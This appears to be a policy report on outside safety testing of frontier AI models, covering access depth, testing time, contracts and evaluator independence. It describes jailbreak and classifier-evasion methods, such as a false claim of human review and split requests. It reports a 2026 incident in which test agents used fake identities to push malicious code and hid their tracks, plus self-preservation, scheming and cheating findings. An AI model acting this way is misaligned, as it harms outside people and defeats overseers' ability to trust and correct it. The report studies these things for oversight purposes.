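The table shows what companies told FLI, and some of the answers give little detail. Zhipu AI answered "yes" in July 2025 but explained that it "intend[ed] to share" its model with organisations it preferred not to name, which describes a plan and not necessarily a finished test. In December it named a tester, a research academy under China's industry ministry, but said only that the subject was general safety issues. xAI reported no outside testing of Grok 3 and then helpful-only access for Grok 4, but nobody outside the company can check this because it didn't name anyone who had received access.

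The question also asks for the highest level of access granted to any evaluator, so a company can report deep access even if only one evaluator had it. In July 2025, OpenAI selected three levels, from the standard API to helpful-only, which suggests that different evaluators got different levels of access.

The blank entry for Anthropic understates how much access the company gives evaluators. Its 2026 answer named only UK AISI's cyber tests and referred FLI to its published documents. Those documents describe deeper access than most entries in the table do. For example, UK AISI could see Opus 4.7's full reasoning.

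The 2026 answers also add names that are missing from the evaluators' own lists. Google DeepMind said Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Apollo's public list contains no Google model. Meta named eight organisations for Muse Spark, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio. Since the question was about testing before public release, Meta's answer suggests Apollo saw Muse Spark before its launch. OpenAI said METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR was short of capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

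### What depth bought in 2025

The most detailed evidence on the value of deeper access comes from tests of safeguards. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how UK AISI and CAISI had attacked its safeguards over the previous months.

UK AISI began working on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received:

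- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- helpful-only models
- the company's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the chain of thought of its monitors, the models that watch conversations for signs of danger

OpenAI also turned off selected protections so the testers could attack one part of the system at a time, and stopped the automatic bans that would have closed their accounts.

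UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work for many harmful requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some flaws were in the monitors, which OpenAI improved by training and by measuring them against the jailbreaks UK AISI had found. Others were in how OpenAI had set up the product, where dangerous material could get in or out without any monitor checking it.

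According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the protections were substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have been caught and banned before finishing one.

CAISI found a different kind of flaw in ChatGPT Agent. Its team discovered two security vulnerabilities that each seemed useless to an attacker at first. The team then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents and got past the product's protections in about half of its attempts. Under certain conditions, this would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

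Anthropic gave the two institutes a range of versions, from a model with no protection to one with every safeguard. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. They also saw the scores that Anthropic's classifiers (the filters it trains to detect dangerous conversations) gave each attempt. Customers learn only that a filter blocked a request, but the scores let testers tell whether their last change had brought the attack closer to working.

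The institutes got dangerous text past some early classifiers by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed it. They also disguised requests or split them into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic fixed the false-review flaw directly. Another attack exposed such a general weakness that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one method. It didn't report how long the repairs took.

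Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include, but the institutes have confirmed the outline. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both companies with providing the in-depth access that the work needed, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST also refers to concrete security improvements. Nobody can show how many of the same flaws a team with ordinary access would have found. CAISI carried out its attack on the released version of ChatGPT Agent, though its early access had helped it understand how the product worked.

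OpenAI also pointed out that it bans real attackers and that they can't read its monitors' reasoning, so they would have a much harder time finding some of these failures. The exercise was therefore more useful for finding what needed fixing than for estimating how often criminals would succeed.

Access this deep may not last. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* contrasts the cooperation of 2025 with Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 a year later without a British pre-release test.

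### Is it enough to test a model from outside?

Researchers call a test "black-box" when the tester can only send inputs and study outputs. Testing a helpful-only model through an API is still black-box testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument that such tests fall short.

They argue that a model can receive more different inputs than anyone could ever try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures, such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A black-box test can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but it can't prove that there isn't one, however many good answers the model gives. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

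Testers with access to a model's internals have better tools. They can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and have a program use those calculations to search for an input that breaks the safeguards. Attackers already benefit from this indirectly. They developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on models with published weights, then found that the attacks worked on the closed models too. It seems perverse for official testers to have weaker methods than attackers do.

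Casper and colleagues aren't neutral. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access, and another, Max Tegmark, is FLI's president. But they acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, that nobody has yet thoroughly analyzed a large model, and that attacks written without inside access are still among the most effective against language models. So an evaluator given the weights now might not find much more at first.

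*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for black-box testing. A black-box test still works when a developer changes the model's design, testers can repeat it cheaply, and it measures the behaviour that users will meet. But the paper defends black-box access as the *minimum* an auditor should have, which brings it closer to the case for deeper access than it sounds. Neither position gives much support to a developer that offers only the public version.

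The more serious objection concerns security and trade secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights can use it without safeguards, and a competitor could learn a lot from the training methods. In 2021, Google lobbied the European Union over its AI law, saying there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. OpenAI's policy is to give testers a release-ready version by default and deeper access only when a test needs it, under strict security controls.

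To reduce the risk, a developer can keep the weights on its servers and let testers run their own programs on the model's internals, perhaps after developing those programs on a mock version of the model. A developer can also have testers work in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear inspectors work on site. The employee-like access that Anthropic gave METR in 2026 is a partial step toward this. Financial auditing already uses confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules for a similar purpose. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own staff may be the bigger danger to its secrets, since rivals regularly hire them.

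A tester who collects enough of the right numbers from inside a model may be able to reconstruct part of it, and designing an API that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem. It's also unclear whether companies could hold outside inspectors to secrecy as firmly as employees without new laws. Still, these security concerns are a much stronger reason not to hand over a copy of the weights than not to let testers work with them under supervision, and they hardly explain why a company would refuse to provide a helpful-only model through an API.

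### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

Besides the risk of leaks, testing can affect people outside the test. In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing with their hacking filters switched off took action against real people on the open internet.

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent gets a task such as finding a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, the institute turned off the developers' filters against hacking, which it can do as a trusted partner, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

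On 28 July, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

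Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it admitted that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being careful.

UK AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. Later that day it cut off all its users' access to the models and briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre, as Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports.

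The missing filters were only part of the cause. UK AISI itself had opened the internet connection, had not told the agents what they mustn't do with it, and had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also went outside the task in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. The institute couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

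Deep access was nonetheless part of the problem. The public couldn't get either model in this configuration, and an evaluator who receives a more dangerous version than customers do must also contain it better than they would. UK AISI said it had accepted open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. It has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time, and it is adding live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and planned to have METR review the incident.

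Developers have had similar incidents in their own work, so the episode is a weak reason for them to withhold their least protected models from outside evaluators. On the day UK AISI disclosed its incident, OpenAI reported two more cases of its own models escaping tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

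## How long testers get, and which version they test

Even an evaluator with deep access to a model needs time to test it. The testing window runs from the evaluator's first access until the model's release, and the evaluator has to report results before the developer decides to go ahead.

Evaluators spend some of the testing period on setup. New models handle tools and instructions a little differently, so evaluators may need several rounds of fixes before they get fair results, as the American and British institutes did with o1.

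Long tasks also take a long time to run. UK AISI's simulated 32-step network attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 ten attempts at it, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Its performance kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limit. More generally, UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears, so an evaluator who runs short of time or tokens will tend to underestimate the model.

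Developers often cap how fast evaluators can send queries, so each test takes up more of the testing window. If all ten attempts at the network attack run to their limit, they use one billion tokens in total. That takes about 17 hours at a million tokens a minute and about a week at 100,000.

### The longest windows developers report

In its company surveys, the Future of Life Institute asks for the longest period of continuous access any outside evaluator had before release. Companies choose from set ranges and also report whether they capped queries. "Raised cap" in the table means evaluators could send more queries than customers but still had a limit.

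| Model | Longest window | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2 to 3 weeks | Raised cap |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Not given |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Raised cap |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Raised cap |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apparently 2 to 3 weeks | Raised cap |
| xAI Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Raised cap |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4 Plus | 3 to 5 weeks | No cap |
| Z.ai GLM-4.6 | Not given | No cap |
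| Meta Muse Spark | Unclear | Raised cap |

None of the companies gave a figure for its query cap. OpenAI and Google told FLI that query rates sometimes depended on what was technically feasible, and Google said it set them to suit each tester. Anthropic hasn't given FLI a figure for either the testing window or the query cap.

xAI reported the longest window, but for evaluators it didn't name, and Zhipu AI's figure may describe only a plan. Google's window seems to have shrunk between the two Gemini models. One possible reason is that Google didn't count Gemini 3.1 Pro as a new flagship under its safety framework, as it told the Future of Life Institute in answer to another question.

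The figures are maximums, and some evaluators get much less time. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. It tested the model with knowledge questions, longer biology tasks and open-ended conversations, but frequent refusals limited what it could learn from one set of tasks. It also didn't systematically try to jailbreak the model, so it remained unsure whether a highly motivated user could get round the safeguards.

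The survey answers can also understate how long testers had access. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before release, but OpenAI reported two to three weeks. FLI asked about continuous access, so an interruption might explain the difference.

OpenAI gave some testers of GPT-5.6 more time. Four private teams began attacking the model's safeguards on 3 June 2026, five weeks before its release on 9 July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The White House's request to limit the release may have lengthened that period.

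Even when outside testers get a model before its public release, the developer may already be using it internally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, and it gave the same answer for GPT-5.5. xAI said that outside tests of Grok 4 finished before broad internal use.

### Seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5

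In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI wrote that it got access to a snapshot of the model on 22 September 2025. Anthropic launched the model seven days later, on 29 September, according to Promptfoo (2025), which tests the security of AI models. That gave UK AISI five working days and a weekend, minus the time Anthropic needed to add the findings to the card.

UK AISI called its work a "preliminary exploration". It placed the snapshot in artificial scenarios where the model learned that it would be replaced, and an automated judge counted how often the model acted to preserve itself. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 1.9 times as often as the snapshot, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.3 times as often. UK AISI also analysed transcripts to see how the model justified its actions, and began to check the result by changing parts of the scenarios.

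In 16.6% of cases, the snapshot also produced unprompted remarks that it was being tested, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. This made its good behaviour harder to trust, because in at least some of Apollo's tests it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning included a suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo couldn't rule out that this partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured.

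UK AISI did this much testing in a week partly because it built on existing work, including a testing tool that Anthropic had shared before publishing it. It warned that its figures were useful for comparing models but didn't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. It was still trying to make the tests more realistic and rigorous.

On 26 November, eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5's release, UK AISI published a fuller account of its alignment tests on that model and two other Claude models. In a week, the testers had been able to compare the snapshot with older models and notice a warning sign, but not to work out how far the warning sign undermined the comparison.

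### The complaints of April 2025

On 10 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper they'd had "just days" for evaluations that would normally get several months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the story the next morning.

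Testers had six months with GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who called the shorter schedule "reckless". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, drawing on the same report, says that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a tester with a few days would presumably have missed them.

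Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, replied that the company had a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness. In his reply, which TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) also covers, he defended the overall approach without denying that testers were getting less time.

The eight people were anonymous, but METR made a similar complaint publicly within a week. In its evaluation of o3 and o4-mini, dated 16 April, METR wrote that it had tested the models in "a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. It expected that more effort would produce higher scores, so its results for o3 were closer to a minimum than to a measurement of what the model could do. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* drew attention to METR's statement.

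OpenAI's survey answer for o3 doesn't contradict this, because one evaluator may have had more than two weeks while others had a few days, and METR may have considered even two weeks short. The longest testing period OpenAI reported for o3 was still a small fraction of the six months that testers had with GPT-4.

### When the tested version is not the released one

Even with a long testing window, an evaluator may not see the version that the developer releases. ARC never received the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. One complaint to the Financial Times was that OpenAI had given testers less advanced versions than the ones it later sold.

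Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so an early checkpoint may behave differently from the public version. Testing one does leave time to fix whatever the evaluator finds, whereas results from the final version are accurate but usually come too late to change much. For o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators both early checkpoints and the versions it intended to launch. This is sensible if evaluators have time to repeat the most important tests on the later version.

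The tested version sometimes differs little from the released one. The two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested "differ slightly" from the released model, and SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released one. Anthropic found no significant differences between the Sonnet 4.5 snapshots it had shared and the final model, at least in the behaviour that it and the evaluators had studied. But further training of Claude Opus 4 roughly halved the rate of scheming in some of Apollo's tests. An evaluator can't tell from a snapshot how much the model will change, and usually has to rely on the developer's account of the changes afterwards.

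FLI asked companies in 2026 whether they had released the same version that went through their final round of safety evaluations. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said yes. Google DeepMind said there had been "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests, and that its model card summary hadn't mentioned them. The same explanation appears under OpenAI's name, including the references to Google's model numbers, presumably because of an editing mistake, so there is no usable answer from OpenAI.

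Google's changes may well have been trivial, but "very minor" is Google's own description. A yes doesn't necessarily describe outside testing, because the question also covers each company's own evaluations. Anthropic answered yes for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, but UK AISI had tested snapshots of that model for sabotage.

### GPT-5.5 and the repair that UK AISI could not check

The same problem affects safeguards, which a developer can change without retraining the model. This mattered a great deal for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI released it to the public in April 2026 and relied on safeguards to keep its most dangerous hacking abilities from most users. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the 32-step network attack, succeeding in one of ten attempts. Anthropic had restricted access to the first, Mythos.

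OpenAI built those safeguards in layers. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a second model, which blocked answers that OpenAI considered too risky. OpenAI could also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it gave vetted security professionals a separate way to get more help.

UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak produced prohibited answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so UK AISI couldn't verify whether the final set-up worked. OpenAI released the model anyway. It didn't explain in the system card what the problem was, or whether there had been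 time to correct it before the launch.

OpenAI also cited as evidence campaigns in which outside experts tried to get past the hacking safeguards. These campaigns helped OpenAI compare successive versions of the safeguards and confirm that later ones better resisted attacks it had already seen. The final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that the campaigns had found and OpenAI had verified.

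This evidence has some value because it concerns the configuration that OpenAI launched. But OpenAI didn't name the testers, report how long they spent on the final version, or make clear whether they tried UK AISI's jailbreak. Blocking known attacks also reveals little about how hard it would be to find a new one.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak, the model solved 10% of the hacking tasks in an early round of tests, and none after further changes to the safeguards. UK AISI still found new universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing.

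The week GPT-5.5 came out, Shakeel Hashim argued in the AI newsletter Transformer (*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026) that without a check by UK AISI, the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the repaired safeguards might be strong, and that monitoring and account bans added protection. But he thought no developer should decide alone whether its model is safe to release, and pointed out that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same.

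Hashim's main point holds. UK AISI had shown that the safeguards could fail, and it never got to test the repair properly. The phrase "only OpenAI's word" may sound a little unfair because OpenAI did use outside testers, but readers know those testers' results only through OpenAI's summary.

### What a retest rule would require

A retest rule would require a developer to let evaluators test again after it fixes a fault they found. According to FLI's summary, the European Union's code of practice already commits signatories to giving outside evaluators adequate time. A retest rule would reserve some of that time for testing after the last important change.

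The developer would first have to settle on the model and safeguards it intends to launch, then give the evaluator a connection that behaves like the finished product. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-5.6, giving private testers a custom connection that mirrored the product. A quick check at the start should catch a configuration problem like the one that stopped UK AISI, and the evaluator's testing time should start only once the connection works.

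The evaluator would also need enough time to invent new attacks, because repeating the old one shows only whether the developer has blocked it. This wouldn't necessarily delay a release for long. UK AISI's first attack on GPT-5.5 took six hours, so two or three working days would have allowed a longer attempt on the repaired version.

Deciding what should happen when the safeguards fail again is harder. UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards and OpenAI repaired them over several rounds, and UK AISI often needed only hours to develop a new jailbreak. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to block the attacks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A rule that allowed release only after testers found no jailbreaks might have kept GPT-5.6 off the market indefinitely.

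As in 2025, UK AISI had inside information that real attackers lack about the safeguards. OpenAI accepts that every model will probably have some universal jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and difficult to find. A retest rule could apply the same standard by setting a minimum number of hours that the safeguards must withstand expert attack under stated conditions. A weaker rule could allow release after a failed retest if the developer published the result first.

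The rule would also have to define which changes require a retest. Developers adjust safeguards often, including after launch, and requiring a full retest each time would discourage quick fixes. A narrower rule could require a retest only when an evaluator has broken the safeguards and the developer believes it has fixed them. That would have covered GPT-5.5, but not the late fine-tuning of Gemini 3.1 Pro. For changes to the model itself, evaluators could rerun a few of their original tests and investigate further only if the scores changed.

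## Contracts: secrecy, payment and the right to publish

A retest rule would have to go into the contract between a developer and its evaluators. These contracts also specify what an evaluator must keep secret, whether it gets paid, and whether it can publish unfavorable results. Outsiders rarely see them, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts.

### What OpenAI's testers agree to

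OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative. They seem to come from at least two kinds of agreement, because some passages use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator and another refers to a "Researcher". A particular tester may have agreed to only some of these terms.

The confidentiality clause covers anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research, as well as the evaluator's own work under the contract. It also covers the contract itself, so the evaluator can't make the terms public without OpenAI's permission. The clause exempts information that was already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it rightfully got from someone else.

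A model, including any individual version or snapshot, is "non-public" if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the date the evaluator proposes to publish. Everything a non-public model produces is confidential, and so is any work the evaluator creates or discovers by using it. For example, if a tester gets an unreleased model to write a working attack on a piece of software, the attack, the success rate and the tester's analysis are all confidential.

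The evaluator may still use its work for research, publication and teaching, but only for non-commercial purposes. Before publishing, it must submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply. A slow reply could matter as much as a refusal, since a finding published two months after a release can't affect that release.

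When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's summary. OpenAI seems to have used this right narrowly. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But the informal understanding is weak protection for METR because OpenAI keeps the legal right to block some conclusions.

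In the "Researcher" excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. An evaluator with this contract who learned in July 2025 how an early checkpoint of GPT-5 behaved could write about it freely from July 2027, unless the behaviour counted as a trade secret. Details of how OpenAI trained the model would probably stay secret for much longer. Two years is a long time in this industry. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in eleven months.

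An evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires, but it must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts have no exception for warning a government about an urgent danger, although other clauses or whistleblower laws might allow such a warning.

Secrecy also affects how evaluators work internally. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename. This presumably makes leaks less likely, but fewer colleagues can check the work.

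### What changes when the model is public

Under the "Researcher" excerpt, an evaluator can publish results non-commercially without approval if they come from the version that OpenAI has made generally available. The excerpt expressly excludes results from versions that never became public. Since developers often give testers early checkpoints, much of a pre-release test can stay confidential even after the finished model is released.

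OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that evaluators need approval to publish results from pre-release testing, but not results from evaluations they run independently on the deployed model. An evaluator can therefore repeat its tests independently on the public version and publish the new results without approval.

Repeating the tests takes time and money, and some findings can't be recovered that way. If an early checkpoint deceived people more often than the final model does, tests of the final model won't reveal the difference. An evaluator that used a helpful-only model can't repeat that part of its work, because that model has no public version.

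### Other developers' terms

The table shows the terms for each company's leading model in late 2025. Most of the information comes from the Future of Life Institute, which used survey answers and company documents. The payment terms for OpenAI come from OpenAI's own description.

| Developer and model | Who writes the public summary | Whether the evaluator may publish alone | Who pays | Whether the developer stores prompts and answers |
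|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | OpenAI, sometimes jointly; it has the final say | After review; freely for independent tests of the public version | OpenAI offers payment or credits | Not if the evaluator asks and it is technically feasible |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | After review and possible redaction | Not stated | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | Not stated | Google DeepMind | No, but some testers agree to share them |
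| Meta, Llama 4 | No information | No information | No information | No information |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not stated | After review and possible redaction | Not stated | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Yes, after release, without approval | Not stated | No |

Most readers learn about outside tests from the developer's system card, so whoever writes the card's summary of those tests has a lot of influence. OpenAI lets evaluators check the facts in its summaries before release, but it decides what to include. The entry for Anthropic is a little unfair, because its card for Sonnet 4.5 also included UK AISI's own account of its tests.

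Google DeepMind kept the most control over the write-up. Its outside testers chose their own methods, then handed over their analyses, raw data and test materials. Google's staff rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports. Google described the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro as civil society and commercial organisations with relevant expertise, but it didn't name them, so readers couldn't ask them whether they agreed with the ratings. By 2026 it had named three organisations that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

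Z.ai's publication terms look the most generous, but there is reason for caution. Five months earlier, as Zhipu AI, the company ticked four publication arrangements in its answer to the Future of Life Institute, including reproducing evaluators' reports without redactions and publishing them after possible redactions. These two could apply to different evaluators, but at that point the company wrote only that it intended to share its model.

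**Payment.** OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline. Google pays testers for their time. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the frontier developers. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts no funding for other engagements. Its public reports disclose which arrangement applies.

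Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Developers would no longer pay their own evaluators directly. But the money would still come from the industry, and evaluators would still need each developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

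### Why stored prompts matter

An evaluator's test questions lose much of their value if the developer keeps a copy. The developer could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model would then score better without any change in what the test is meant to measure. Most work on outside access has focused on protecting the developer's secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection too, because without it their independence and results are hard to fully trust.

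The usual solution is zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's published policy is to use it for external evaluations. OpenAI offers it on request, but told the Future of Life Institute that it isn't always possible for new models and products. According to the Institute's summary of the European Union's code of practice, signatories promise not to undermine outside tests by storing or analysing the prompts and answers without the evaluator's express permission.

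Evaluators usually have to take the developer's word that it has deleted the data. In case a company breaks its promise, SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it doesn't share with any outside organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. SecureBio also adds unique pieces of text, called canary strings, to its tests to make leaks easier to detect, and gives developers only summary scores so they can't train for particular tasks.

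When an evaluator tests a model through an API, even private tasks normally pass through the developer's servers in readable form. In August 2026, AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, published a pilot in which it tested Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the pilot kept each side's secrets from the other by using hardware attestation, in which a chip proves cryptographically what software it is running. The evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process.

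### How METR reports redactions

METR responds to secrecy by listing what the developer showed it, what it had to leave out, and whether the missing material affected its conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the list included two versions of the model, its raw reasoning text, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

When a reader asked about the redactions in METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR replied that it had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that the redactions had not changed METR's conclusions or tone.

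The fullest example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR its complete report, including five passages that it cut from the public version. METR then considered:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed
- whether the stated reasons were accurate
- whether the cuts fairly balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's
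- whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had attributed four redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and thought "public safety and operational security" would be a better label for the fifth. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would disadvantage Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little disadvantage. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

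Anthropic also had to approve METR's own review before publication. METR submitted the text on 4 March 2026 and published it on 12 March. It made one change as a result of Anthropic's feedback, rewording a minor criticism to reveal less about how training differed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR stated that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail. It also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, and said that METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

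This is much more useful than just saying that a document was "redacted for confidentiality". But it covers only the passages that Anthropic marked as cut, and a company can also leave information out of a report from the start. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published the many things it told METR privately. Some of that information changed METR's verdict. METR had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training rewarded models for seeking power, but downgraded it to minor after Anthropic shared more results from its checks. METR reported that an automated scan had failed on 4% of the training environments, but readers can't examine the rest of the evidence.

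The same problem came up two months later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had no marked redactions to assess, but the Anthropic report it examined relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

A pilot with several companies in early 2026 gave METR somewhat more freedom to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot as a meaningful improvement on contracts that had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. Companies could still remove or anonymise their non-public information, but METR stated that, apart from cuts noted in the text, they removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies could also leave the pilot without an announcement at any point before they approved the use of their information, for example if they disliked where the work was heading.

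### Does the need for access soften the findings?

An evaluator that needs approval to publish and an invitation to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access. This can happen without censorship, since researchers may choose less awkward questions or milder words themselves.

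OpenAI responds that payment never depends on the results. That would rule out a fee for a favourable report, but a company can still pay in full for a critical report and then not invite the evaluator back. An evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, has no income from the developer to protect, but it still needs the developer's permission to access the next unreleased model.

Better evidence comes from published critical reports, including Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 and METR's account of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

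In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. Because readers can see what METR wrote before Anthropic responded, they can more easily tell whether METR softened its criticism.

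Criticism didn't end these relationships, either. Apollo and METR both tested later Claude models, and METR published two further reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting in October and November. Apollo lists no Claude model after Opus 4.6, but there is no evidence that its refusal to assess that model was the reason.

These cases make it unlikely that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely suppress bad results from their best-known testers. They are weaker evidence about subtler pressure, because the public would not know if a company had blocked a report or an evaluator had toned one down in advance. In its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's February reports, METR criticized the company's evidence but agreed that the overall risk was very low. A harder test would be a report rejecting a developer's main safety conclusion shortly before an important release. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 came closest, but it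 concerned a version that Anthropic then trained further.

### The evaluators' own standard

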